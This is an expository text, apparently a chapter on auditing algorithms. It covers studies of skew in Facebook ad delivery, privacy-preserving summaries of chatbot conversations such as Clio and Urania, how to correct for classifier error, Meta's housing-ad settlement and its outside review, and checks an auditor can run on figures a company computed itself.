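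Facebook didn't report race, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook's report by region then showed how many people of each race had seen an ad. To make sure they were measuring race and not geography, the researchers ran their housing ads again with the regions swapped. They excluded the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen regions.

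They then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five images for each. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75% Black. For the housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

A further experiment tested whether users' reactions to the ads caused this. The researchers made pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. Facebook still delivered the "male" squares to more men than the "female" ones, in proportions matching those for the visible pictures. Users couldn't have caused the difference, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing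 the audience itself.

### Controlling for qualifications

Facebook could still have argued that it showed the lumber ads to men because more men were qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this objection by pairing jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different shares of women. About 98% of delivery drivers at Domino's were men, for example, while more than half of those at Instacart were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If an algorithm considers only qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach the same share of women.

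The researchers ran each pair with three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a significant skew that followed the existing workforces. The skew shrank but mostly persisted when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to apply, so the advertiser's choice of goal couldn't fully explain it.

Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests was significant, and only barely. This is weak evidence of bias, because nine tests of a fair system have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But it isn't strong evidence of fairness either. LinkedIn reported location but not gender, and withheld the count for any county with two or fewer recipients. In the runs for which the researchers published a breakdown, the withheld counts made up 31% to 44% of impressions. The remaining 300 to 500 impressions per ad were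 enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 9 to 11 points. A large skew is therefore unlikely, but the tests could easily have missed one of 5 points.

### Testing education ads

These results predate a system that Meta, Facebook's owner, introduced in 2023 to reduce such skews in housing ads and later extended to job and credit ads. The next test was of education ads, which the system didn't cover. In America, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones, and graduates of for-profit colleges often do worse financially. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that also admitted about half or more of their applicants and offered online degrees. They ran the ads between April 2023 and April 2024, using audiences of 15,000 Black and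 15,000 white voters.

The first ads used neutral text and showed no people. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. For one pair of colleges, the gap was 7 points. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people, so this gap was at least 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. With realistic ads, which showed a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one, the gap grew to 11 points.

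The researchers also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the ad of the public university paired with it. In all three comparisons, the private university's ad had the larger share of Black viewers, and two of the differences were statistically significant.

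Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs. A user may know one college's name or have relatives who went there, and the researchers could reduce these influences but not remove them. The test also can't show whether Meta's software used race itself or learned from past clicks that Black users responded more to for-profit colleges. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a significant difference in results can be enough to require the platform to justify it, whatever the cause. The method also depends on voter records that list race. Without them, an auditor would have to infer race and allow for the errors.

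Other researchers have repeated or adapted the design. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated the 2019 findings on job ads with European audiences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of Meta's bias-reduction system by running two copies of each ad, one with the system and one without.

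## Auditing chatbots from summaries of conversations

An advertising platform's log already records what an auditor wants to count, such as who saw which ad. A chatbot's log is mostly text. It has no column showing that a user asked for medical advice or that the answer was dangerous, so someone has to classify the conversations before anyone can count them. Companies give this job to language models, because staff can't read millions of private chats. An auditor who receives the counts therefore depends on labels that someone else's software assigned to text the auditor can't read.

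### How Clio works

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study how people use it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly these steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Its answers are at most two sentences long, and its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code extracts simpler features, such as the number of messages.

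2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into k clusters. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats.

3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The second condition is necessary because one person can have hundreds of chats.

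4. A larger model receives 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a short description that fit the first set but not the second.

5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group.

6. The larger model arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But these protections depend on language models following instructions and have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that private details from a chat can still leak through such layered safeguards.

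Anthropic's safety team uses Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. An outside auditor sees only clusters that meet the minimum size and pass the privacy check, so the company can notice patterns that the auditor can't.

### What Clio's accuracy figures cover

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the right one. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It was only 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Some of those categories overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid the material probably also lowered the score. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long chats about several topics.

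These figures all measure how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about. An auditor is more likely to ask how the chatbot behaved, such as whether it flattered the user or gave unsafe advice. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests didn't cover judgements about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotions, so the accuracy figures are not evidence that those judgements are reliable.

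The wording of a question can also produce false findings. If auditors ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the results will include faults even where there were none, so Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". Cluster titles also tend to be exaggerated. For example, a correct answer that Claude gave without hedging may be grouped under "overconfidence".

Cluster sizes are not a good measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a single topic may be split among several of them. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai chats cover more than one topic. Anthropic advises researchers to count with fixed categories and use the clusters to learn what those categories contain.

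### Fixed categories in the ChatGPT study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of messages from May 2024 to June 2025. The research team included staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A language model sorted each message into fixed categories by topic, type of request and whether it was for paid work, and no human read the messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

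A change that large would remain after correcting for a poor classifier. If the model had mislabelled 10% of the messages in each direction, the corrected shares would be about 54% and 75%.

The researchers also compared users by job and education, which required data from outside OpenAI. They used a data clean room, a secure environment that combines datasets but releases only totals. According to the United Nations University, the researchers could run only pre-approved queries and got results only for groups of at least 100 users. They found that educated users in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. An auditor could use a clean room to check whether a chatbot gives worse answers to some groups, if another body holds the group labels and the company approves the query.

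OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a release that covers July 2024 to December 2025, with noise added for differential privacy. The release samples messages uniformly, whereas the 2025 study sampled conversations and took one message from each. This choice can greatly change how common a topic appears. If 90 users each have a two-message chat about recipes and 10 users each have a 40-message chat about loneliness, loneliness accounts for 10% of the conversations but 69% of the messages.

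The release also leaves out deleted conversations, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and users who gave their age as under 18. An audit of harm would therefore miss teenagers and users OpenAI had caught breaking its rules, who are among the people it most needs to cover. These exclusions may not matter much in a study of how people use ChatGPT at work.

### Urania and differential privacy

Adding noise to counts in fixed categories is straightforward. Clusters are harder to protect, because a written description can reveal something about one person even if the count beside it is noisy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, solves this by withholding the conversations from the model that writes the descriptions.

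Urania chooses the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the keywords with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the cluster's description. Because that model sees only these keywords, the description causes no further privacy loss.

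Urania's privacy protections reduce the detail in its summaries. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. Urania recovered 91% of those topics with no noise, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of conversation had disappeared.

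Even the strictest privacy setting was fairly loose. The privacy losses of its steps add up to an ε of 5, which allows a result to be about 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. At the weakest setting, the total is 17. The guarantee covers only one conversation, so a person who has discussed an illness in 20 chats gets much less protection.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer private design, points out that earlier methods for discovering categories mostly release a separate count for each attribute. Like separate published tables, these counts can't show how many chats were both about health and in Spanish.

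### Who chooses the questions

Companies have usually chosen which questions the summaries answer, sometimes together with academics. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026) reports that AI researchers complain that companies release only the data they want others to see. The American non-profit CDT (2024) had suggested using clean rooms and differential privacy to give researchers access to chat logs.

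In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions through Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic (2026), each group got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford group found that in over half of its sample, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

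The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final questions, and its staff ran them on Claude conversations and checked every cluster before release. They removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters, depending on the study. Anthropic could ask for changes to a group's text to protect privacy or its own confidential information, prevent misuse, or correct errors, but it had no say over the conclusions.

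The researchers could thus publish embarrassing findings but could not insist on access. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision on what data to share. It also left business customers out of the sample. METR's topic overlapped with Anthropic's own study of about 400,000 coding sessions, so readers will be able to compare METR's conclusions with the company's.

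The pilot also showed how hard it is to write a good question without reading the answers in context. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, since every new dataset required another privacy review. WildChat users tend to make casual and creative requests, and some questions that worked well on their chats produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected its wording had led to misleading clusters.

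### Correcting for classifier error

Even a well-worded question gets some wrong answers, and when the auditor is looking for something rare, these can outnumber the right ones. Suppose a company reports that its classifier flagged 1.0% of chats for dangerous medical advice. The classifier's sensitivity, another name for its true positive rate, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of harmless chats that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99.5%. If p is the true share of dangerous chats and q the flagged share, then

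$$q=p\cdot\text{sens}+(1-p)(1-\text{spec}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}=\frac{0.005}{0.795}\approx 0.63\%.$$

About half of the flagged chats are therefore harmless. The result barely depends on sensitivity. If that were 70% or 90% instead, the true share would be 0.72% or 0.56%. But a tiny change in specificity can overturn it:

| Specificity | Rightly flagged, per 100,000 chats | Wrongly flagged, per 100,000 chats | True share of dangerous chats |
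|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 901 | 99 | 1.13% |
| 99.7% | 703 | 297 | 0.88% |
| 99.5% | 503 | 497 | 0.63% |
| 99.2% | 202 | 798 | 0.25% |
| 99.0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.0%, harmless chats alone would produce every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative answer, so at least one input is wrong.

Even when overall accuracy is high, most of the chats placed under a rare topic can belong elsewhere. Clio put 6% of the artificial chats under the wrong topic. If those errors were spread evenly over the other 19 topics, each topic would wrongly receive about 0.3% of the chats on other subjects. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of real traffic, the chats wrongly placed under it would outnumber the correct ones by more than three to one.

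Comparisons between languages can go wrong in the same way. Suppose dangerous advice appears in 0.63% of both English and Georgian chats, but the classifier's specificity is 99.5% in English and 99.0% in Georgian. It will flag 1.0% of the English chats and 1.5% of the Georgian ones. An auditor might then wrongly report that Georgian speakers face a 50% higher risk. The correction has to use the error rates for each language, just as an audit with inferred group labels needs the error rates for each group.

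Trends are easier to measure if the classifier and the mix of chats stay the same. If the flagged share rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the true share has risen from 0.63% to 0.88%. The flagged share understates the proportional growth because it includes a constant rate of false flags. But if the company replaced its classifier between the two measurements, a 0.2-point drop in specificity could explain the whole increase. The auditor should ask the company to run both classifiers on the same month of chats.

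### Measuring the error without reading the chats

An auditor can estimate a classifier's error rates without seeing the conversations. The company can have people label a sample using the auditor's written definitions, without knowing which chats the classifier flagged. It then releases only a confusion matrix comparing the readers' labels with the classifier's. Two people should read each chat independently, and the auditor should ask how often they agreed. If the auditor doesn't want company staff to label the chats, outside readers could do it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

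When cases are rare, most of a random sample is wasted on obviously harmless chats. The auditor could instead ask for 400 flagged chats and 5,000 unflagged ones. In the example above, the readers would confirm about half of the flagged chats and find about six dangerous ones among the rest. The estimate is then

$$0.01\times 0.503+0.99\times 0.00127\approx 0.63\%,$$

with a margin of roughly 0.11 points either way. Reading a purely random sample of the same size would give a margin of about 0.21 points.

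Some companies use public chats instead. OpenAI compared its classifiers' labels with human judgements on WildChat. A critical essay, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that Chatterji and colleagues used only 149 conversations. That is enough to catch serious errors in a category like "not for work", which covers more than half of all messages, but not in a rare one. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 149 harmless chats, its false positive rate could be as high as 2%, twice the share of chats flagged in the medical example.

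Synthetic test conversations can provide a much larger sample. The auditor writes them, probably with the help of a language model, and so knows the right label for each in advance. The company runs the same version of its classifier on them and returns the results. Since no user's privacy is at stake, the auditor can also read every chat that the classifier got wrong. About 19,000 harmless chats are enough to measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points. If the auditor translates the same chats into Georgian, they can compare each chat with its translation, and any difference in the flag rate comes from the language or the translation.

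Artificial chats can be too easy to classify, however. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A test set without harmless chats like these would overstate the specificity.

The auditor can find likely near misses by asking for the results of two classifiers in each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues compared their safety classifiers with a separate score for how concerning each chat was. The cluster averages mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they diverged pointed to errors. For example, the safety classifiers flagged only 31% of the chats in a cluster of "unconstrained" role play with sensitive themes.

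### Which questions summaries can answer

Labelled conversations are good for measuring how common a broad type of use is, how it is changing and how it differs between large groups. Location comes from account or network data, so regional comparisons of total use don't need a classifier. For example, PPC Land reports Anthropic's finding that the 20 countries that use Claude most per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months before. These comparisons often leave out small groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* compared only languages with at least a million active users.

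Rare but serious cases are difficult for the same reason. Suppose one chat in 100,000 contains instructions for self-harm, and the company withholds clusters of fewer than 100 chats. A sample of 250,000 chats would contain two or three such cases, too few to appear in the summary. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100, and analyzing it would cost only about $5,000 at Clio's 2024 rate of roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations. But a classifier with the error rates in the medical example would correctly flag about 80 of those chats and wrongly flag some 50,000 others.

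Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's clusters. They couldn't, but they did link one cluster to a particular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the unusual behaviour that an auditor may be looking for.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to detect with these methods. A chatbot might encourage a user's delusion a little more each day, even though no single message looks alarming. In the Signals release, OpenAI's classifiers saw at most the ten previous messages as context, and OpenAI had separated the messages from users' accounts. Clio can process a whole conversation, but it reduces the conversation to a sentence or two and doesn't connect it to the same person's other chats. An auditor could ask the company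 to label each user's full history and release only counts of users. The company would then have to validate the classifier separately on long histories, which are harder to fake convincingly and more sensitive to read than short ones.

Clustering, unlike sorting into fixed categories, can reveal a problem that nobody thought to define, if the problem is common and distinctive enough. Clio, for instance, found a network of accounts that were generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. However, clustering by topic can miss a new kind of harm that is spread over many ordinary topics. If a chatbot gave bad advice in chats about cooking, pets and tax, the cases would be scattered among the clusters for those topics, and the auditor would not see the bad advice.

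## Checking figures that the audited organisation computed

An auditor who receives only totals can check the arithmetic but not the records behind it. If a lender reports that it approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, the auditor can confirm that this is 60%. But the lender may have had 1,200 applicants and left out 200 it rejected, which would make the true rate 50%. This section describes two cases in which companies supplied incomplete data, and then the checks an auditor can use.

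### Meta's housing ads settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on protected traits, such as race and sex, to decide which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty, and build a system to reduce the disparities. When the two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

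Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), works by changing bids. Facebook holds an auction whenever it can show someone an ad. An ad's score in the auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a rating of the ad's quality. Meta usually sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf. While a housing ad is running, the VRS measures who has seen it, then raises or lowers later bids to bring the audience closer to a target mix.

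The target for each group is its "eligible ratio". Meta takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting, adds up the ad impressions they received over the previous 30 days, and calculates each group's share. The "delivery ratio" is the group's share of the impressions of the ad itself. The settlement then defines variance, which here has nothing to do with the statistical variance used to measure noise, as

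$$\text{variance}=\frac12\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible ratio}_g-\text{delivery ratio}_g\right|.$$

Suppose the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, but men receive 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes with BISG.

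The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10% or at most 5%. Since the end of 2023, 80.1% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions have had to meet the 10% limit for race, so Meta could exceed the limit for almost a fifth of them and still comply.

### What the reviewer could verify

The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse one row for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each row contains a scrambled ID, the eligible audience's past impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group, and the variance that Meta calculated.

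Guidehouse recalculates the variance of each ad and then the coverage. In its first five reports, starting with the one for early 2023, Guidehouse found no difference between its coverage figures and Meta's. This is unsurprising because both companies applied the same formula to the same numbers. The match rules out a mistake in the final calculation, but Guidehouse had no independent way to verify the impressions or their breakdown by group.

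It couldn't see which ads were missing either. In May 2024 Meta told Guidehouse that its calculation had left out 30,063 housing ads that advertisers had also placed in another special category, such as jobs or credit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for January to April of that year shows what happened to coverage when it added them back:

| Ads with at least 300 impressions | Target | Meta's figure | With the missing ads | Worst case for all known problems |
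|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 58.4% |

Meta still met every target, but its margin on race at the 10% limit shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4, and to 0.2 in the worst case. A slightly larger omission could have turned a failure into a pass, and Guidehouse's recalculation would still have matched Meta's figures exactly.

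The worst case also allows for a fault in how Meta estimated the eligible ratio. Meta measures it on a sample of about 6,000 users per ad, but for part of January some samples were much smaller. Guidehouse treated more than 385 users as enough, because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That margin is too loose for a test with a 5% limit, since an error of 5 points in the target could by itself decide whether an ad passes. It probably made little difference here, because at least 99.6% of ads had larger samples throughout.

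Sources also differ on how the target, the eligible ratio, is defined. Imana and colleagues, who evaluated the VRS in 2025, describe it as a share of all ad impressions, whereas Guidehouse, citing the settlement, counts only impressions of housing ads. If Guidehouse is right, past bias could become part of the target. Suppose an audience is half women, but a biased algorithm gave them only 40% of last month's housing ad impressions. The target would then be 40%, and an ad with that share of its impressions going to women would have a variance of zero.

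### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues didn't need Meta's compliance data, because they bought ads and compared the results that any advertiser can see. They ran two copies of each ad and declared one a housing ad, which activated Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) for that copy. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

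The researchers tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Every audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

Without the VRS, race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs in which it was tested. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Sex variance was usually below 5% even without the VRS.

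The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads. This is somewhat circular, because it guarantees that those ads will be close to the target on average. But a separate figure supports the estimate. Black users received 42% of impressions on average with the VRS, and they made up about 43% of the accounts Meta had matched to the uploaded lists. The outside test therefore supported Meta's central claim about housing ads.

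The VRS changed delivery much less for job and credit ads, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. Black users received 43% to 44% of impressions of the hair-product ad when the researchers declared it as a housing ad, 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% without the VRS. Guidehouse's reports can't show this difference because they cover only housing. The settlement's targets don't apply to job or credit ads, and Meta hasn't published any targets for them.

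The test also measured reach and cost, which Meta doesn't report to Guidehouse. With the VRS, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The two copies of each ad ran on different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so rival ads may have affected the copies differently in some pairs. These differences should partly cancel out across the 36 pairs.

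It might be reasonable to pay more for a more equal audience, but the researchers found a cheaper way to get one. They split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in each group than one VRS campaign with the same budget. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes.

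### How an ad can pass without helping anyone

The fall in reach doesn't count against Meta, because variance depends only on each group's share. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions from men and 400 from women, and the target is half each. If Meta cuts both numbers to 350, the variance falls from 10% to zero even though both groups see the ad less, which is called levelling down. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the VRS reduced reach in both groups.

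Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each account for half the impressions. The variance is zero if the target is an equal split, even though the ad reached 100 times as many men as women. Calculating variance separately for race and sex can also miss a bias against a combination of the two. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, can have zero variance on both measures even though no Black women see it.

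Coverage has a similar weakness because it gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. A company that exempted a random 19% of these ads from a fairness rule would exempt about 19% of impressions, but one that exempted the largest 19% would exempt 78.9%.

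There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest ads. Guidehouse already has the number of impressions for each ad, so it could check by calculating what share of all impressions came from ads within the limit. To check for levelling down, it would also need figures on reach and cost, and ads that ran without the VRS for comparison. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the same evaluation, recommends that such systems aim for equal reach and that platforms give outsiders the data to audit them.

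Meta's published defence is that it kept its agreement. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, its vice president of civil rights, Austin (2023), points out that the reviewer verified compliance and says that the industry's approaches to fairness are still evolving. The outside test supports the compliance claim. Austin's post doesn't address the findings on reach and cost because it was last updated in December 2023, before the evaluation.

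### When noise hides the cause of a discrepancy

Meta adds differential privacy noise to the counts by race, both when the VRS adjusts bids and when Meta reports to Guidehouse. Noise usually makes an ad look worse, because if the audience exactly matches the target, any error makes the measured audience differ from it. But Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for May to August explains that Meta replaces negative noisy counts with zero, which can make some small ads look better.

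Suppose an ad has 300 impressions and none go to Black users, whose eligible ratio is 11%. The variance is at least 11%, so the ad should fail the 10% test. If Meta adds Laplace noise of scale 10 (an invented figure) and replaces negative results with zero, the reported count for Black users will be 5 on average. That reduces the group's gap to about 9.4 points, and the ad may pass. Guidehouse considered Meta's method reasonable and concluded that the method didn't affect the verdict.

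Imana and colleagues object more broadly that if an outsider's measurements disagree with Meta's, Meta can attribute the difference to noise, and nobody can test that explanation without knowing how much noise there is. For an ad with 300 impressions split evenly between two groups, noise of scale 10 typically shifts a group's share by 3.3 percentage points, while noise of scale 1 shifts it by 0.3. A discrepancy of 3 points would therefore be normal at scale 10 but very suspicious at scale 1.

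Imana and colleagues report that Meta did not disclose ε in its public documentation or to the reviewer. Guidehouse says the January 2023 agreement between Meta and the Justice Department defines the noise parameters. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but Meta could resolve this by publishing the noise scale, without weakening anyone's privacy.

The researchers also question whether the noise is necessary. Anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can already estimate their race with BISG, and Guidehouse is presumably under strict legal terms. This is a good argument about the race estimates, but exact counts could also help someone work out whether a particular person had seen an ad, which isn't public information.

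### The missing half of Facebook's users

An earlier error at Facebook was much larger, and nobody outside the company noticed it for more than a year. It was in the data on shared links that Facebook had given researchers through an academic partnership called Social Science One, and that Allen and colleagues compared with a panel of internet users. In September 2021 the company admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those who hadn't interacted with enough political pages for Facebook to infer their leanings.

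Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the problem by comparing the data with a report that Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed posts. The two should have agreed but didn't. Facebook called the omission a technical error.

The omission mattered because people who follow politics closely differ from everyone else in what they click on. Correcting it lowered Facebook's fake news figure from 10% to 7%. Researchers could not have found the error by checking the sums in the original tables, because the sums were correct but covered the wrong population. If Facebook had also given the number of users covered, researchers would probably have spotted the mistake at once by comparing it with the number of users in the United States and Canada that Facebook regularly reported to investors.

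### Sums and possible fractions

The easiest checks require only the figures the auditor already has. Suppose a company reports that its system flagged 33.4% of a group of 40 people. Thirteen people would be 32.5% and fourteen would be 35.0%, so no whole number of people gives 33.4%. Either the percentage is wrong or the group wasn't 40 people, perhaps because the company dropped some people with missing data.

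A group of 40 can produce only 41 of the 1,001 possible percentages with one decimal place between 0 and 100, so a made-up figure would pass this test about 4% of the time. For a group of 500 it would pass about half the time, and for groups of 1,000 or more the test is useless. The test also doesn't work on counts with added noise.

Published rates must also be consistent with each other. In the invented hospital, 10% of group A deteriorated, the software caught 70% of them, and 43.75% of the group's flagged patients deteriorated. Chouldechova's formula then gives a false positive rate of 10%. If the hospital had reported 5%, at least one of its four figures would be wrong.

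Auditors can also compare totals for the same people split in different ways. Guidehouse found that for 0.87% of housing ads, the total impressions by sex and by race differed by more than 20%. Meta had innocent explanations. For example, it doesn't estimate race for users in postcodes with fewer than 100 adults, or when fewer than ten people saw an ad that day. Guidehouse also recalculated the results with every affected ad counted as a failure, including those with a similar mismatch in the eligible audience. Coverage for sex at the 10% limit fell only from 94.2% to 93.3%.

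If the organisation adds noise, such sums will never match exactly, but the auditor can calculate how much they should differ. For example, if one table has two counts by sex and another has four counts by race, all with independent Laplace noise of scale 10, the two totals will typically differ by about 35 and only rarely by more than 70. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 200.

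These checks are good at finding mistakes and carelessly fabricated figures, but they don't catch a company that deletes unfavourable records and then calculates everything correctly from the rest.

### Comparison with independent sources

To detect missing records, the auditor needs a figure from another source, such as a census, a regulator's statistics or a panel of volunteers. Figures that the organisation produced for another purpose are especially useful. A lender that reports 10,000 loans to an auditor and 14,000 to its investors has to explain the difference.

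The two sources have to describe the same population, or the comparison may create a false alarm. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether someone in California earns more than $50,000. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by only about 1 percentage point between men and women. When the researchers estimated that gap by running the model on people from other states, they were wrong by about 13 points on average. An auditor who used another state's population as a benchmark could have accused an honest company of hiding a large disparity.

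### Test cases with known totals

Auditors can also supply data for which they already know the answer. Guidehouse did this with an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads. Meta ran the data through its own software for sampling users, estimating race and adding up impressions, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The two counts of users in each racial group differed by no more than about 0.02%, which Guidehouse attributed to noise added to protect privacy.

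Besides confirming the arithmetic, this test led Meta to the fault that had made some of its real samples too small. Meta found it when looking further into the results for an earlier period. But test data can reveal a fault only if it passes through the faulty step. To catch the 30,063 missing ads, the artificial dataset would have needed ads in more than one category, and Meta would have had to run it through the step that selected which ads to count.

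Live tests cover more of the process. An auditor can buy real housing ads, record the impressions Meta reports to them as an advertiser, and then ask for the scrambled IDs of those ads. Each ad should appear in the compliance data with roughly the same total. If the company has left out 5% of ads at random, 60 test ads have a 95% chance of including at least one missing ad. Since omissions often aren't random, the auditor should include unusual cases, such as ads in two categories or ads that an advertiser stopped halfway through.

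An auditor who receives only totals can check them using volunteers whose activity is known. If 500 volunteers from a small town use a service in an agreed week, the company's user count for that town and week should be at least 500, allowing for any noise. The company mustn't be able to recognise the volunteers, or it could handle their records properly and neglect everyone else's.

### Repeated queries

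An auditor can check whether the records have changed by asking for the same figure twice. The count of March loan applications reported in June should match the count reported in April, unless the lender can explain the revision. It also helps to vary the request, for example by asking for a total in April and the same total split by branch in June. Someone who altered the first answer by hand would have to remember to alter the second to match.

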